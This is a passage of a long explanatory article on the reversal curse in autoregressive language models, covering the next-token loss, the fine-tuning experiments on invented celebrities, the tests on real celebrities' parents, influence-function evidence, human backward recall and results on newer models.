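# The reversal curse and directional knowledge in autoregressive language models

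## Next-token training and the two directions of a fact

The reversal curse is the failure of language models to use a fact in the opposite order from the one in which they learned it. For example, a person who reads the invented sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*" can answer both "What did Uriah Hawthorne compose?" and "Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*?" A language model trained on that sentence will often answer the first question but fail at the second. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) named the effect in *The Reversal Curse*. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 on such sentences, and it answered almost no questions correctly in the opposite order. The effect also occurs in newer models. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) taught facts in one order to Qwen 3.5, a small model built for step-by-step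 reasoning, and it answered at most 3% of the opposite questions correctly.

In the training sentence, "Uriah Hawthorne" comes first and is the source, while "*Abyssal Melodies*" comes later and is the target. A forward query gives the source and tests whether the model can produce the target, and a reverse query does the opposite. A model has the reversal curse if, when it has to answer from what it learned in training, it succeeds on forward queries but fails on reverse queries about the same facts.

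### How a model learns from text

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. An autoregressive language model, the usual kind behind chatbots, produces text one token at a time. It computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far, then picks one, appends it and repeats. It computes these probabilities using its weights, usually billions of adjustable numbers, which hold whatever the model retains from its training.

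Training starts from the probability of a whole text. If the tokens are x₁ to xₙ, the chain rule of probability splits it into one factor per token:

p(x₁, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The bar means "given". *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks* (2026) derives the rule from the definition of conditional probability, first for two tokens and then by induction for any number. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a change of sign makes it a quantity to minimise, the next-token loss:

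L = Σₜ −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

With natural logarithms, a token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds about 0.69 to the loss, and one given probability 0.001 adds about 6.9. After each batch of text, the training program computes the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would alter the loss, and moves the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of next-token training, on a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, for instance to make a model answer questions instead of just continuing the text. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models from scratch on paragraphs about made-up people, with sentences such as "Name#1 is the father of Name#2", and then fine-tuned them on questions and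 answers drawn from those sentences. The fine-tuning questions covered only some of the people. When asked about the others, the best models still answered correctly more than 95% of the time on jobs and about half the time on family and friendships. The models had learned those facts in pretraining and the question-and-answer format in fine-tuning.

### The direction that the loss leaves out

In the sentence "Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*", the model predicts "Abyssal" from "Uriah Hawthorne composed", so the loss falls if the title becomes more probable after the name. Training therefore raises p(target | source). The loss also includes terms for predicting "Uriah" at the start and "Hawthorne" after "Uriah". These make the name more probable in general, but they cannot connect it with the composition, which has not appeared yet. No term contains p(source | target), the probability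 that a reverse query depends on.

Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, reduce the point to a text of two tokens. Its probability equals p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁), and it also equals p(x₂) · p(x₁ | x₂). The chain rule guarantees that the two products agree for any real probability distribution. Next-token training fits only the first product, though, and the model computes p(x₁ | x₂) from a different input, so its answers need not agree. (The general definition that Kitouni and colleagues give covers every order in which one could predict the tokens of a text.)

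*CONTESTS* (2024) gives a toy example of inconsistent probability estimates for two words, each either "yes" or "no". In one pair of estimates, the second word has a 0.9 probability of being "yes", and the first has a 0.9 probability of being "yes" if the second is. The probability that both are "yes" is then 0.81. In another pair, the first word has a 0.1 probability of being "yes", and the second has a 0.1 probability of being "yes" if the first is, so the probability that both are "yes" is 0.01. No single distribution fits all four estimates. A milder inconsistency also appears between separate models. In theory, a model trained on a body of text forwards and one trained on it backwards should reach the same perplexity, a measure of average loss per token, but *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models* (2025) cites several experiments that found differences.

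A gap in the loss does not prove that reverse queries must fail, because the same weights produce both conditionals and learning one could improve the other. People who write "A is B" often write "B is A" nearby, so a model that had learned this pattern would assign a higher probability to "B is A" after training on "A is B". Berglund and colleagues make this argument and describe the reversal failure as a failure to learn how to learn. They tentatively suggest that an update on "A is B" may store information about B in the model's representation of A. Changing the representation of B as well would be useful later, but the update depends only on how well the model predicted B from A.

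Two later results support that explanation and suggest that the reverse conditional has to be trained directly. Jeon and colleagues prove that in a simplified one-layer model, the forward loss gives no gradient to the weights needed for the reverse answer. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, studied training methods that hide words and have the model restore them, which do produce correct reverse answers. When they changed the training so that the model never had to restore the source, reverse accuracy fell to 0% on all three datasets where they could run the test.

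### What consistent probabilities would give

Bayes' rule states what a model with mutually consistent probabilities would answer:

p(name | description) = p(description | name) · p(name) / Σₙ p(description | n) · p(n)

The sum in the denominator runs over all candidate names n. Each term on the right-hand side is either forward knowledge or an estimate of how common a name is.

Suppose there are 30 equally likely names, and the model assigns the description a probability of 0.5 given the right name and 0.001 given any of the other 29. By Bayes' rule, the right name should then have a probability of 0.5 / (0.5 + 29 × 0.001) = 0.5 / 0.529, or about 94.5%, given the description. A uniform guess among the 30 names would give it 1/30, or about 3.3%. The complete reversal curse looks like the uniform guess, because the description makes the correct name no more probable than a random one.

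So the forward knowledge is sufficient in principle, but to fill in the denominator the model needs one forward query per name, which means 30 queries here and 3,000 with 3,000 candidates. Testing a name that somebody has already proposed takes only two. One query about Hawthorne and one about some other name are enough to show that the description is 500 times more probable under Hawthorne.

Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, show a model carrying out roughly this search in words. They fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on facts about invented celebrities, then trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, with rewards for correct answers. Asked about the free-diver who swam with the mythical Kraken, the model recalled what 22 other celebrities had done and rejected each of them before it reached Dominic Mullins.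 Each check ran in the forward direction, from name to deed, so the model never had to invert a fact.

However, the method is unreliable. It works only if the right name comes up as a candidate, and Chaudhry and colleagues had added training examples in which the task was to give a random name from the set, so that the names would come up at all. The descriptions the model recalls must also be correct. In the successful trace, the model attributes one detective series to two different authors and does not correct the contradiction.

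### Recall, recognition and checking

The difference in cost between finding a name and testing one is a reason to keep three tasks apart.

| Task | What the model sees | Example | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | The question only | Who composed *Abyssal Melodies*? | Near zero |
| Recognition | The question and some options | The same question, with four names | 25% |
| Checking | A complete claim | Uriah Hawthorne composed *Abyssal Melodies*: true or false? | 50%, if half the claims are true |

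A model can do well at one of these and badly at another on the same fact. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) tested invented facts with both open questions and four-option multiple choice. When the facts put the name first, the models often picked the right name from the options but could hardly ever produce it themselves. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar comparison on facts from Wikipedia, defining direction by the order in which the two entities appear in the article. For most of the current models tested, reverse questions were harder to answer from memory but no harder in multiple choice.

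Checking claims needs its own scoring because a model can either reject a true claim or accept a false one, and some false claims are harder to reject than others. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) point out in *The Future of Facts* that a model can reject "Banana" as the French capital far more easily than it can reject London. The proportion of true and false claims also affects accuracy. If one claim in ten is false, a model that always answers "true" is right 90% of the time. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract max(α, 1 − α) from the accuracy, where α is the share of false claims, so that a model gets no credit for always giving the same answer.

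Direction can also affect how well a model checks a false claim. Suppose a claim credits *Abyssal Melodies* to someone other than Hawthorne. If the model has learned about that person's work, a forward query on their name reveals a mismatch. If it has learned nothing about them, the forward query provides little evidence, and firmly rejecting the claim would require retrieving Hawthorne's name from the title, which is a reverse query.

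This difficulty concerns facts stored in the model's weights. It nearly disappears when the fact is in context, meaning in the text the model is reading. Berglund and colleagues put each statement into the prompt, after three worked demonstrations, and had GPT-3 models of four sizes restate it in the other direction. Every model scored 100% in both directions, except the smallest, which scored 96.67% in one. The models could therefore reverse a statement, at least when it was in the prompt, so a test of the reversal curse has to keep the fact out of the prompt.

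### Which facts can be turned round

The shorthand "A is B" can mislead. Jeon and colleagues write the general case as A R B, where R is a relation, and the valid reverse as B R⁻¹ A, where R⁻¹ is the inverse relation. The form of R⁻¹ depends on R.

Some relations, such as friend and spouse, are symmetric. If A is the spouse of B, then B is the spouse of A. Other relations have an inverse with a different name, such as mother and son. "A is the mother of B" implies "B is the son of A" only if B is male, but it always implies "B is the child of A."

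For many relations, the reverse query has many correct answers. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example "dogs are a type of mammal", which reverses to "mammals include dogs", although "cats" would be an equally good completion. A consistent model has to spread its probability over all the correct answers. If ten are equally good, each should get about 10%, so a low probability for any one of them is not a sign of the reversal curse.

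Some statements cannot be reversed by swapping the names. "Alice likes Bob", an example from Kitouni and colleagues, implies that Alice is among the people who like Bob, but not that Bob likes Alice. A model that swapped the names in every sentence would do well on a careless test despite having learned something false. A fair reverse query has an answer that follows from the training statement, and it is easiest to score when only one answer is right. The Hawthorne example meets both conditions because the invented description belongs to one person.

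People want to oversee AI by having models check the output of other models, but it is an open question whether a model can check everything it can produce. Davidson and colleagues found that models learn to verify a new fact before they can produce it, but that after a fact has changed, they may accept both the old answer and the new one. For reasoning tasks, *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that training a model to generate answers does not make it better at checking them.

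## Fine-tuning on invented celebrities

A test of the reversal curse needs facts that the model has seen in only one order. Outsiders cannot confirm this for facts about real people because they do not know what a company's training text contained, so Berglund and colleagues used invented people. They had GPT-4 write pairs of names and descriptions, each description meant to fit a single person, such as Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". They divided the pairs at random into three subsets of 30. Every training sentence put the name before the description in the name-first subset and after it in the description-first subset. The both-orders subset gave each fact in both orders, but never in the same document.

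Each fact had 30 different wordings in each order used. This made 900 short documents for each one-order subset and 1,800 for the both-orders subset, and Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on all 3,600. They added the 30 both-orders facts to help the model and did not test it on them. By training on these facts in both orders, the model could have learned to reverse the other 60.

For the test they wrote ten new wordings per fact in each direction, some of them questions and some of them unfinished sentences, and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected words exactly. The largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, gave these results, averaged over three training runs:

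| Order in training | Forward queries | Reverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The two forward scores differ partly because a name is easier to match word for word than a description. Comparing the two sets of questions whose answer is a name is more informative. The model named 96.7% of the celebrities whose descriptions came first in training and none of those whose names came first. The questions had the same form, and the celebrities were assigned to the subsets at random.

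### The probability of the right name

Exact matching counts only the answer that the model produces. If training had raised the probability of the right name from one in a million to one in a thousand, the model would still have scored zero. Berglund and colleagues therefore also gave the model the description from each name-first fact in ten wordings and recorded the log-probabilities of the right name and a randomly chosen wrong name.

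In one run of the 175-billion-parameter model, the average log-probability was −10.47 for the right names and −10.28 for the wrong ones. If these are natural logarithms, the probabilities are about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000, so the right name was, if anything, slightly less probable. Berglund and colleagues repeated the comparison in twelve runs, three for each of four model sizes, testing for a difference in means and for any difference between the distributions. Neither test found a significant difference in any run.

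Still, the right name had the lower average in eleven of the twelve runs. The runs are not independent, because they share the same 30 facts, but a bias towards certain names could produce this pattern. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, found such a bias when they repeated the test on the same celebrities with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They compared the probabilities of four names, one right and three wrong, without showing the model the options. Guessing would give 25%, but the fine-tuned model scored close to zero. It had learned which names can follow a description, so it always gave a higher probability to names that had been targets in training, even when the description belonged to a name-first celebrity.

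A bias of this kind could hide a weak link between a description and the right name. A safer comparison keeps the name fixed and changes the description. Berglund and colleagues did this in an additional experiment on prompt tuning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a short series of input vectors placed before the text. They taught Llama-7b, a Meta model with 7 billion weights, the single fact about Daphne Barrington in 30 name-first wordings. They then measured the loss on her name after the correct description and after descriptions of other people. The two losses were very similar, so the correct description did not make the name noticeably more probable. The bias towards familiar targets cannot explain this result, although the experiment covered only one fact, which was stored in the trained vectors rather than the model's weights.

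### What did not help

Berglund and colleagues set out to find a case in which the models would succeed, because one success would have refuted their general claim. None of these changes produced one:

| Change | What they tried | Outcome on reverse queries |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | GPT-3 with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights | Right name no more probable than a random one |
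| Training settings | 20 combinations of learning rate and batch size for the smallest GPT-3, 12 for Llama-7b | Near 0% |
| Paraphrases | 30 wordings of every fact | Near 0% |
| Both-order examples | 30 further facts in both orders | Near 0% |
| More data | 100 facts per subset with 100 wordings each, 40,000 documents in all | 0.0% |
| Prompt tuning | 30 wordings of one fact, ten runs | No link from description to name |

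On the larger dataset, the smallest GPT-3 model scored 99.9% on forward queries about description-first facts but 0.0% on reverse queries. Its forward score on name-first facts was only 9.8%, perhaps because training on a hundred wordings made it less likely to reproduce the exact one that the scoring required.

Fine-tuning can still work on the same celebrities. Lampinen and colleagues later got high scores by having a model write rephrasings and reversals of the training sentences and adding them to the fine-tuning data. The added text includes the missing order, which the attempts in the table all left out.

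### Instructions in two orders

Sentences of the form "A is B" are imperfect test material because "is" has several meanings, and not all of them can be reversed. To avoid the word in another experiment in the same paper, Berglund and colleagues wrote 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web", and turned them into instructions. The question came first in one dataset, where the instructions were to answer a given question with a given answer, and the answer came first in the other, where the instructions were to give a certain answer when shown a certain question.

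For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed directly by its answer, to show the model how to carry out such an instruction. The remaining 100 pairs appeared only as instructions, and their questions formed the test. Berglund and colleagues trained Llama-1 models of three sizes, up to 30 billion weights, with five runs each. The models all answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when the instruction put the question first, and fewer than 7% when it put the answer first.

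Seven percent is more than a model would get by giving random answers from its training. Berglund and colleagues attribute the excess to similarities between the pairs, because a model that answers a question about books with a book title from its training will occasionally be right. In a training run they tracked, the score fluctuated between 0% and 7% without settling, which is more like luck than gradual learning.

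The two datasets contain the same information and the test questions are the same, so neither the difficulty of the answers nor the wording of the test can explain the gap. Here the models failed to follow an instruction even though they had effectively received a thousand examples of how to follow it.

### The same facts in context

GPT-3 could reverse a fact almost without error when the prompt contained it, but the task was easy because the prompt held the one relevant statement and three worked examples. Lampinen and colleagues ran a stricter test, putting the entire celebrity dataset into the prompt of Gemini 1.5 Flash so the model had to find the relevant celebrity among all the others. It scored close to 100% on the reverse queries, which the fine-tuned version had failed almost completely. The advantage over fine-tuning was smaller for comparisons between nonsense words, such as "femp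 are more dangerous than glon", perhaps because such words are harder for a model to tell apart in a long prompt.

The blogger jbetker (2023), in *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*, concluded that the curse concerns how models look up knowledge, not their ability to reason. On this view, a model reasons over what is in its context, and that context determines which facts it can retrieve from its weights. A famous name brings up more facts than an obscure one. The in-context results support the distinction because they show that the models can draw the inference, but that fine-tuning on a fact does not make the fact available for it.

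### From failed answers to a failure of meta-learning

In an early abstract, Berglund and colleagues called the result "a basic failure of logical deduction". In the published abstract, they dropped that phrase and added that models can deduce the reverse when the fact is in context. Their remaining claim is that GPT-3 had not learned from its earlier training that "B is A" becomes more likely once "A is B" has appeared, which is a failure of meta-learning, or learning how to learn.

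Berglund and colleagues caution that a model could in principle have inferred "B is A" and still not write it, because language models learn to predict what people would write, which need not be true. Failure to answer therefore does not prove that the model made no inference. Neither does the probability test, which also measures what the model would write. But it is hard to see why a model that had made the inference would not write it here, since the same model readily named the description-first celebrities in response to the same kinds of question.

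Berglund and colleagues only sketch an explanation for the reversal curse. They suggest that a gradient update is "myopic" and serves only the prediction at hand, but concede that this does not rule out a model that stores the two directions together. They cite earlier work by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited individual facts in a model's weights and found that the edits did not carry over to the other direction.

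Neel Nanda, who studies the internal workings of language models, described a possible mechanism in the comments on the LessWrong post where Berglund and colleagues announced the paper. Suppose a model has learned that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When it reads "Cruise", an early part of the network brings in the information that the previous word was "Tom". A unit that responds to this combination then makes "Mary" more probable as the answer and passes on "Lee" and "Pfeiffer" for the following words. Recalling Cruise from his mother's name would need a different unit, one that responds to her full name and makes "Tom" more probable, and learning the first unit does not create the second. Nanda presented this as an intuition, not a measurement, but *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* reaches a similar conclusion mathematically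 for simplified models, where strengthening the weights from A to B need not strengthen those from B to A.

Some commenters thought the models might be right not to reverse the sentences. "The apple is red" does not become "red is the apple", and a model may be unable to tell which sense of "is" applies. Owain Evans, who managed the project, replied that this uncertainty would still allow some increase in the probability of the right name, whereas the experiment found none. The reply is a good one, because uncertainty about whether a sentence is reversible should only make the increase smaller.

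### The dispute over the training format

OpenAI's fine-tuning service accepted each training example as a prompt and a completion. *Is the Reversal Curse Real?* (Mayne, 2023) challenged the finding with an argument that depended on this format. If the name is in the prompt and the loss covers only the completion, the model is not trained to produce the name. According to Daniel Paleka's summary of the challenge on LessWrong, models could sometimes learn the reverse direction when the whole sentence was in the completion and the example paired a famous name with an invented fact, in this case Tom Cruise and a book he never wrote.

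One of the authors replied in the thread that Berglund and colleagues had trained on both parts, as the appendix states. Paleka then withdrew his explanation of the difference and wondered what effect the change of format could have had. The author also objected that an experiment with a single name cannot show whether training on many sentences about Tom Cruise connects him to the book in particular or only makes "Tom Cruise" a more probable answer to anything.

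The format objection is factually wrong. It would be weak even if the loss had left out the names, because a model cannot learn to connect a name to a description from practice at producing the name before the description has appeared. Lampinen and colleagues found that their model favoured certain names regardless of the description, so the author's other worry was realistic. An experiment would have supported the critics if it had paired several famous names with different invented books, and each title had made its own author more probable than the others. Paleka noted that the published experiments covered only Tom Cruise and one model, GPT-3.5 Turbo.

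### Fine-tuning and pretraining

A stronger criticism came from a commenter named Max H, who argued in the thread that the experiment shows the limits of fine-tuning more than those of the model. He reasoned that a large model has learned before fine-tuning starts that Daphne Barrington is not anyone notable, and fine-tuning has to overcome that. He predicted that order would matter less, or not at all, if the facts were in a strong model's pretraining data, and that small models would do better in fine-tuning because they have less to unlearn.

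The GPT-3 model with 350 million weights failed as completely as the one 500 times its size, which does not fit the prediction about small models. On pretraining, Evans cited a test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on real celebrities and their parents, and a study by Roger Grosse and colleagues, who estimated how much individual pretraining examples affect a model's outputs, using models with up to 52 billion weights. Berglund and colleagues report that examples in which A came before B had far more influence on predicting B from A than examples in the opposite order, which seemed to help only by making B more likely in general. The pattern also held for translation from English into Mandarin. These estimates rest on a series of approximations and concern private models, so they are supporting evidence but not conclusive. Training models from scratch on invented facts is a more direct test, and Zeyuan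 Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li found the same failure that way within days of the first paper.

Fine-tuning on isolated facts also differs from pretraining because real text contains many connected statements about the same subject. Max H suggested following the sentence about Daphne Barrington's film with another, for example that she "also wrote and directed" a sequel. Evans answered that a text with "A is B" followed by "A is also C" contains both orders, because A appears again after B. Ordinary writing often repeats its subjects this way, so pretraining may hide the curse without removing it.

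Lampinen and colleagues found a partial exception when the facts were interconnected. They built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects, replaced the real words with nonsense, and fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on 2,200 short articles about it. The model then did better than chance on reversed statements, although worse than when it was given the articles in context. They suggest that related facts can help a model infer the reversed statements. For example, a model that has read "birds include eagles" and "eagles have wings" can connect eagles with birds through the wings. Complete failure may therefore be typical only of isolated facts, such as the descriptions of the invented celebrities.

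Another commenter questioned whether the failure mattered. The commenter argued that if people cared who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was, they would write about it in that order and the models would learn it. A system that stored every relation in both directions would also, in the commenter's view, waste capacity on relations that do not reverse. Evans agreed that commonly discussed facts tend to appear in both orders, but replied that an important scientific discovery may appear in very few texts if it is recent or neglected.

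### Backward recall in people

Berglund and colleagues compare their result with human memory, writing that people find recall harder backwards than forwards, though they know of no human effect as stark as the one in GPT-3. The psychological studies they cite mostly test immediate recall of short lists, where the evidence is more mixed than the comparison suggests. In *How do we perform backward serial recall?*, Norris, Hall and Gathercole (2019) found that people recalled digits considerably more slowly in backward order, while the timing for sequences of locations was the same in both directions. *Differences in Verbal and Visuospatial Forward and Backward Order Recall*, a review, describes a similar contrast in how much people can recall. Norris and colleagues also list several studies that found no overall difference in accuracy, including three of the five that Berglund and colleagues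 cite.

List recall is only a loose analogy, because a person repeating digits backwards still has the list in mind, which is more like a fact in context than one in the weights. Learning which items go together is a closer parallel. Navarro and Wasserman (2025) tested this with pictures in *Humans exhibit associative symmetry in the absence of backward training*. On each trial, a participant saw one picture, chose between two others and found out whether the choice was right. Each pairing was correct in only one direction. If pattern 5 was the correct choice for object 5, then object 8 was the correct choice for pattern 5, and choosing object 5 was a mistake.

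Object 5 would have tempted someone as the wrong option only if they had formed the reverse link as well as the rewarded one. Among 20 people who learned only such one-way pairs, accuracy was 54% on trials with the tempting option and 71% on the others, where guessing would give 50%. Nineteen of the 20 were less accurate when the tempting option appeared. The effect remained when a one-second gap separated the first picture from the two options. This answered the criticism that earlier human studies could have taught both directions by showing the pictures together. Four pigeons in an earlier version of the task showed no such effect.

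So people formed reverse links even though the training penalised them, whereas GPT-3 formed none that the tests could detect, even when they would have been useful. The comparison is limited because the participants chose between pictures in front of them rather than recalling the answer from memory. People may find recall harder. For example, jbetker can often picture a face on hearing a name but struggles to find the name for a face.

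Evans guessed that people also learn in one direction and then learn the other by rehearsing it, though he called this highly speculative. Someone learning Spanish, for example, repeats "casa, house, casa, house" and so practises both orders. Commenters proposed asking one group of people for the name of Tom Cruise's mother and another group for the name of Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. Jeff Kaufman expected people to show the same asymmetry as the models, while Caspar Oesterheld expected the opposite asymmetry, because he thought many people would recognise the mother's name without being able to produce it.

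## Real people and their parents

Berglund and colleagues used invented celebrities to test for the reversal curse in facts learned through fine-tuning. To test for it in facts from pretraining, they asked GPT-4 about the families of real celebrities. In their main example, GPT-4 could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not answer when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son was. The technology news site The Decoder noted that GPT-4 made the connection only when both names came up in the same chat, when the fact was already in the model's context.

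Berglund and colleagues took the 1,000 most popular people on the film database IMDb and asked GPT-4 for their mothers and fathers. It succeeded 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then gave it each parent's name and asked for a child, ten times per pair. GPT-4 named the celebrity at least once for 33% of the pairs. The paper's chart shows 28%, apparently the average over the ten tries, which is the measure the chart uses for GPT-3.5.

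The 79% is a share of all the parents, but the 33% covers only the pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent. Its forward score on those pairs is 100% by construction, so it failed to reverse two-thirds of the facts it had produced.

Berglund and colleagues also tested the Llama-1 base models, which were pretrained but not further trained as chat assistants. Here they measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct name. Every model was much better at identifying the parent than the child.

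### Other explanations for the gap

Berglund and colleagues call their conclusions tentative because they did not know what the training text contained. They suspect that it rarely puts the parent first, as in "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise", but they could not count such sentences. The Llama test has the same weakness. Researchers have located the mentions of each person or thing in the training text of two other models, GPT-J and Bloom. Berglund and colleagues suggest using that work to find facts that appear in only one order.

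The choice of pairs also favours the forward direction. Suppose a model answers 79% of questions correctly in each direction, and its successes in one direction are independent of its successes in the other. Keeping only the pairs with a correct forward answer would raise its forward score to 100% and leave its reverse score at 79%. Selection alone would then produce a gap of 21 points, but GPT-4's gap was 67. The Llama models' answers were not used to select the pairs, so lucky answers from those models cannot have shaped the list. But the list still contains only facts that GPT-4 could produce from the child's name, and web text probably states most of those facts with the child's name first.

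A third difficulty is that the parents' names are obscure. Far more texts mention Tom Cruise than Mary Lee Pfeiffer, several people may share her name, and some texts use a different name for her. A model could therefore fail because it cannot identify the person in the question. The Llama test does not address this problem either, but the fine-tuning experiments do, because every name in them was equally new to the model. Shared surnames can instead raise the score, since a model could identify Karen Lawrence as Jennifer Lawrence's mother from the surname alone.

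Chat models may also decline to answer personal questions. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 not to reveal information about private people, and the prompt made it easy to refuse. It included an instruction to answer "I don't know" if the answer was unknown, and one of its three worked examples gave that reply to a question about a Kathy Pratt. The base Llama models had no training in refusing, so refusal is the only explanation that the Llama test rules out completely.

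Finally, a parent can have several children, and a correct answer that names a sibling counts as a failure. The ten tries largely solve this problem. If a model named one of a parent's three children at random each time, the celebrity would appear in only a third of its answers but at least once in ten tries 98% of the time. Averaging over tries would therefore give a far lower score than counting any success. GPT-4's scores on these two measures are only five points apart, so siblings cannot explain much of its failure. Siblings matter more in the Llama test, where any probability that a model assigns to a sibling lowers its score.

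### Influence functions and word order

Another way to study pretraining, which Evans mentioned in reply to Max H, is to estimate how much a particular text contributes to a particular answer. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) estimated how the probability of an answer would change if one more text were added to the training data. They calculated this from the trained model because retraining it for every text would take far too much computation.

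Let θ stand for the weights, L(z, θ) for the loss on a text z, and f(θ) for the log-probability of the answer. If z enters the training data with a small weight ε, the best values of θ shift slightly. The influence of z is the rate at which f changes with ε:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

The last factor, with the minus sign, is the direction in which training on z would push the weights. H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the total loss curves in each direction. Its inverse reduces the push in directions where changing the weights would sharply raise the loss on the rest of the training data. The first factor, ∇f(θ), converts the resulting shift in the weights into a change in the answer. A large positive influence means training on z would make the answer more probable.

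Grosse and colleagues applied this to the prompt "The first President of the United States was" and the answer "George Washington". In the most influential training texts, a phrase like the one in the prompt consistently came before the name.

They then wrote their own texts about an invented fact, that the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. Rewording a text hardly changed its influence as long as the meaning stayed the same and the name came after the description. When the name came first, the influence fell considerably, and deleting the words about the presidency made no further difference. So the reversed sentence helped only by making "Zorald Pfaff" more probable in general. The pattern was the same for a second invented fact, about the composition of a substance called gleem.

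The effect also appeared when the prompt was an English paragraph about playing frisbee with a dog and the answer was its Mandarin translation. Most of the 100 most influential texts had English sentences followed by their Mandarin translations. Grosse and colleagues report that swapping the order of the languages reduced the influence at least tenfold, but in the example they print, it fell only about fourfold, from 0.116 to 0.030. A text with the Mandarin alone scored 0.020. Subtracting this leaves 0.096 for the original order and 0.010 for the reversed one, so the part of the influence that depends on the English fell about tenfold.

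Grosse and colleagues suggest that the reversal curse arises because a model's lower layers process the words it has already read, while its upper layers work out the details of the next word. Training on a text that begins with "George Washington" changes how the lower layers represent the name. Producing the name as an answer depends on the upper layers, which have separate weights and do not benefit from that change.

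These results rest on several approximations. The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight, so nobody can compute it exactly for a model of this size. Grosse and colleagues used a simplified version that treats the layers as independent, and they considered only some of the weights in each layer. They also searched only a fraction of the pretraining text. Most importantly, the method estimates the effect of a small change near the finished weights, so it would miss a larger reorganisation during training. Grosse and colleagues accept that models might learn to generalise across word orders through such a reorganisation.

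Later tests of influence functions gave mixed results. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that the functions performed poorly on most tasks, partly because a change in a model's weights does not necessarily produce a matching change in its behaviour. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested three versions by retraining small models on controlled selections of text. High-scoring texts were relevant on average but did not always have the property the researchers were looking for.

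These criticisms mostly concern searching a large body of data for influential texts. They apply less to the word-order test because it compares texts with nearly the same words, so many errors should affect both scores alike. The limitation to small changes still applies, but the fine-tuning experiments partly make up for it because they involved actual training.

### Why common facts hide the curse

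If the training text gives a fact in both orders, the model can learn each direction separately, so a correct reverse answer isn't evidence that the model can reverse facts. Whether both orders appear depends largely on how often people write about the fact. If one mention in twenty puts the parent first, a fact with 200 mentions will appear in that order about ten times, while a fact with five mentions has a 77% chance of never appearing in that order. Berglund and colleagues expect the curse to show up mainly in such rare facts, since a few people and things account for a large share of all mentions and most have very few.

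The original example has become a common fact. Zero To Mastery's *Exercise*, part of an online course, points out that people began discussing Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son online after the paper came out in September 2023. Models trained on later text were probably trained on those discussions too. The course gives no measurements, but the reasoning is sound, so the Pfeiffer question is useless as a test of newer models.

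### Reverse questions in newer models

A better test uses many facts that are not famous examples of the curse. Calderon and colleagues built one from 2,150 facts in Wikipedia articles and gave it to 13 models, the newest being GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. For each fact, they wrote two forward and two reverse questions and collected eight answers to each question. A model passed in a given direction if it usually answered both questions in that direction correctly.

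Each question was written to have a single right answer. For example, one article says that the film *There's Still Tomorrow* premiered at the 18th Rome Film Festival. Other films may have premiered there too, so the reverse question also names the director, Paola Cortellesi. This avoids the problem that Berglund and colleagues had with siblings, but it may make the reverse question easier, because a model could identify the film from its director without using the fact about the festival.

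The main comparison covers facts that a model had stored, meaning it could supply the target when given the Wikipedia text leading up to it. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 passed on 82.9% of these facts in the forward direction and 74% in reverse. Of the 13 models, all but Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse in reverse. Because the storage check tests whether a model can produce the target, it could favour forward questions, as the choice of celebrity pairs did. Calderon and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on all the facts, and reverse questions were still substantially harder.

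The gap is much smaller than GPT-4's on celebrities' parents, but the two tests are too different for the comparison to measure progress. "Forward" here means only the order in which one Wikipedia article gives the fact, and other texts may well give it in the opposite order. That would also explain why the models sometimes failed only in the forward direction. Of the facts that the larger models missed in at least one direction, they missed 40–50% only in reverse, 15–30% in both directions, and the rest, at least a fifth, only in the forward direction.

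Rare facts were harder to recall even when the models had stored them. Calderon and colleagues compared rare facts, from the least-viewed fifth of the Wikipedia pages, with popular facts, from the most-viewed fifth. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Without reasoning, it could recall 63.3% of the stored rare facts and 84.6% of the stored popular ones. A fact counted as recalled in this comparison only if it passed in both directions. The result fits the idea that rare facts expose the curse, but it could also reflect a general difficulty with rare facts.

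### Reasoning before the answer

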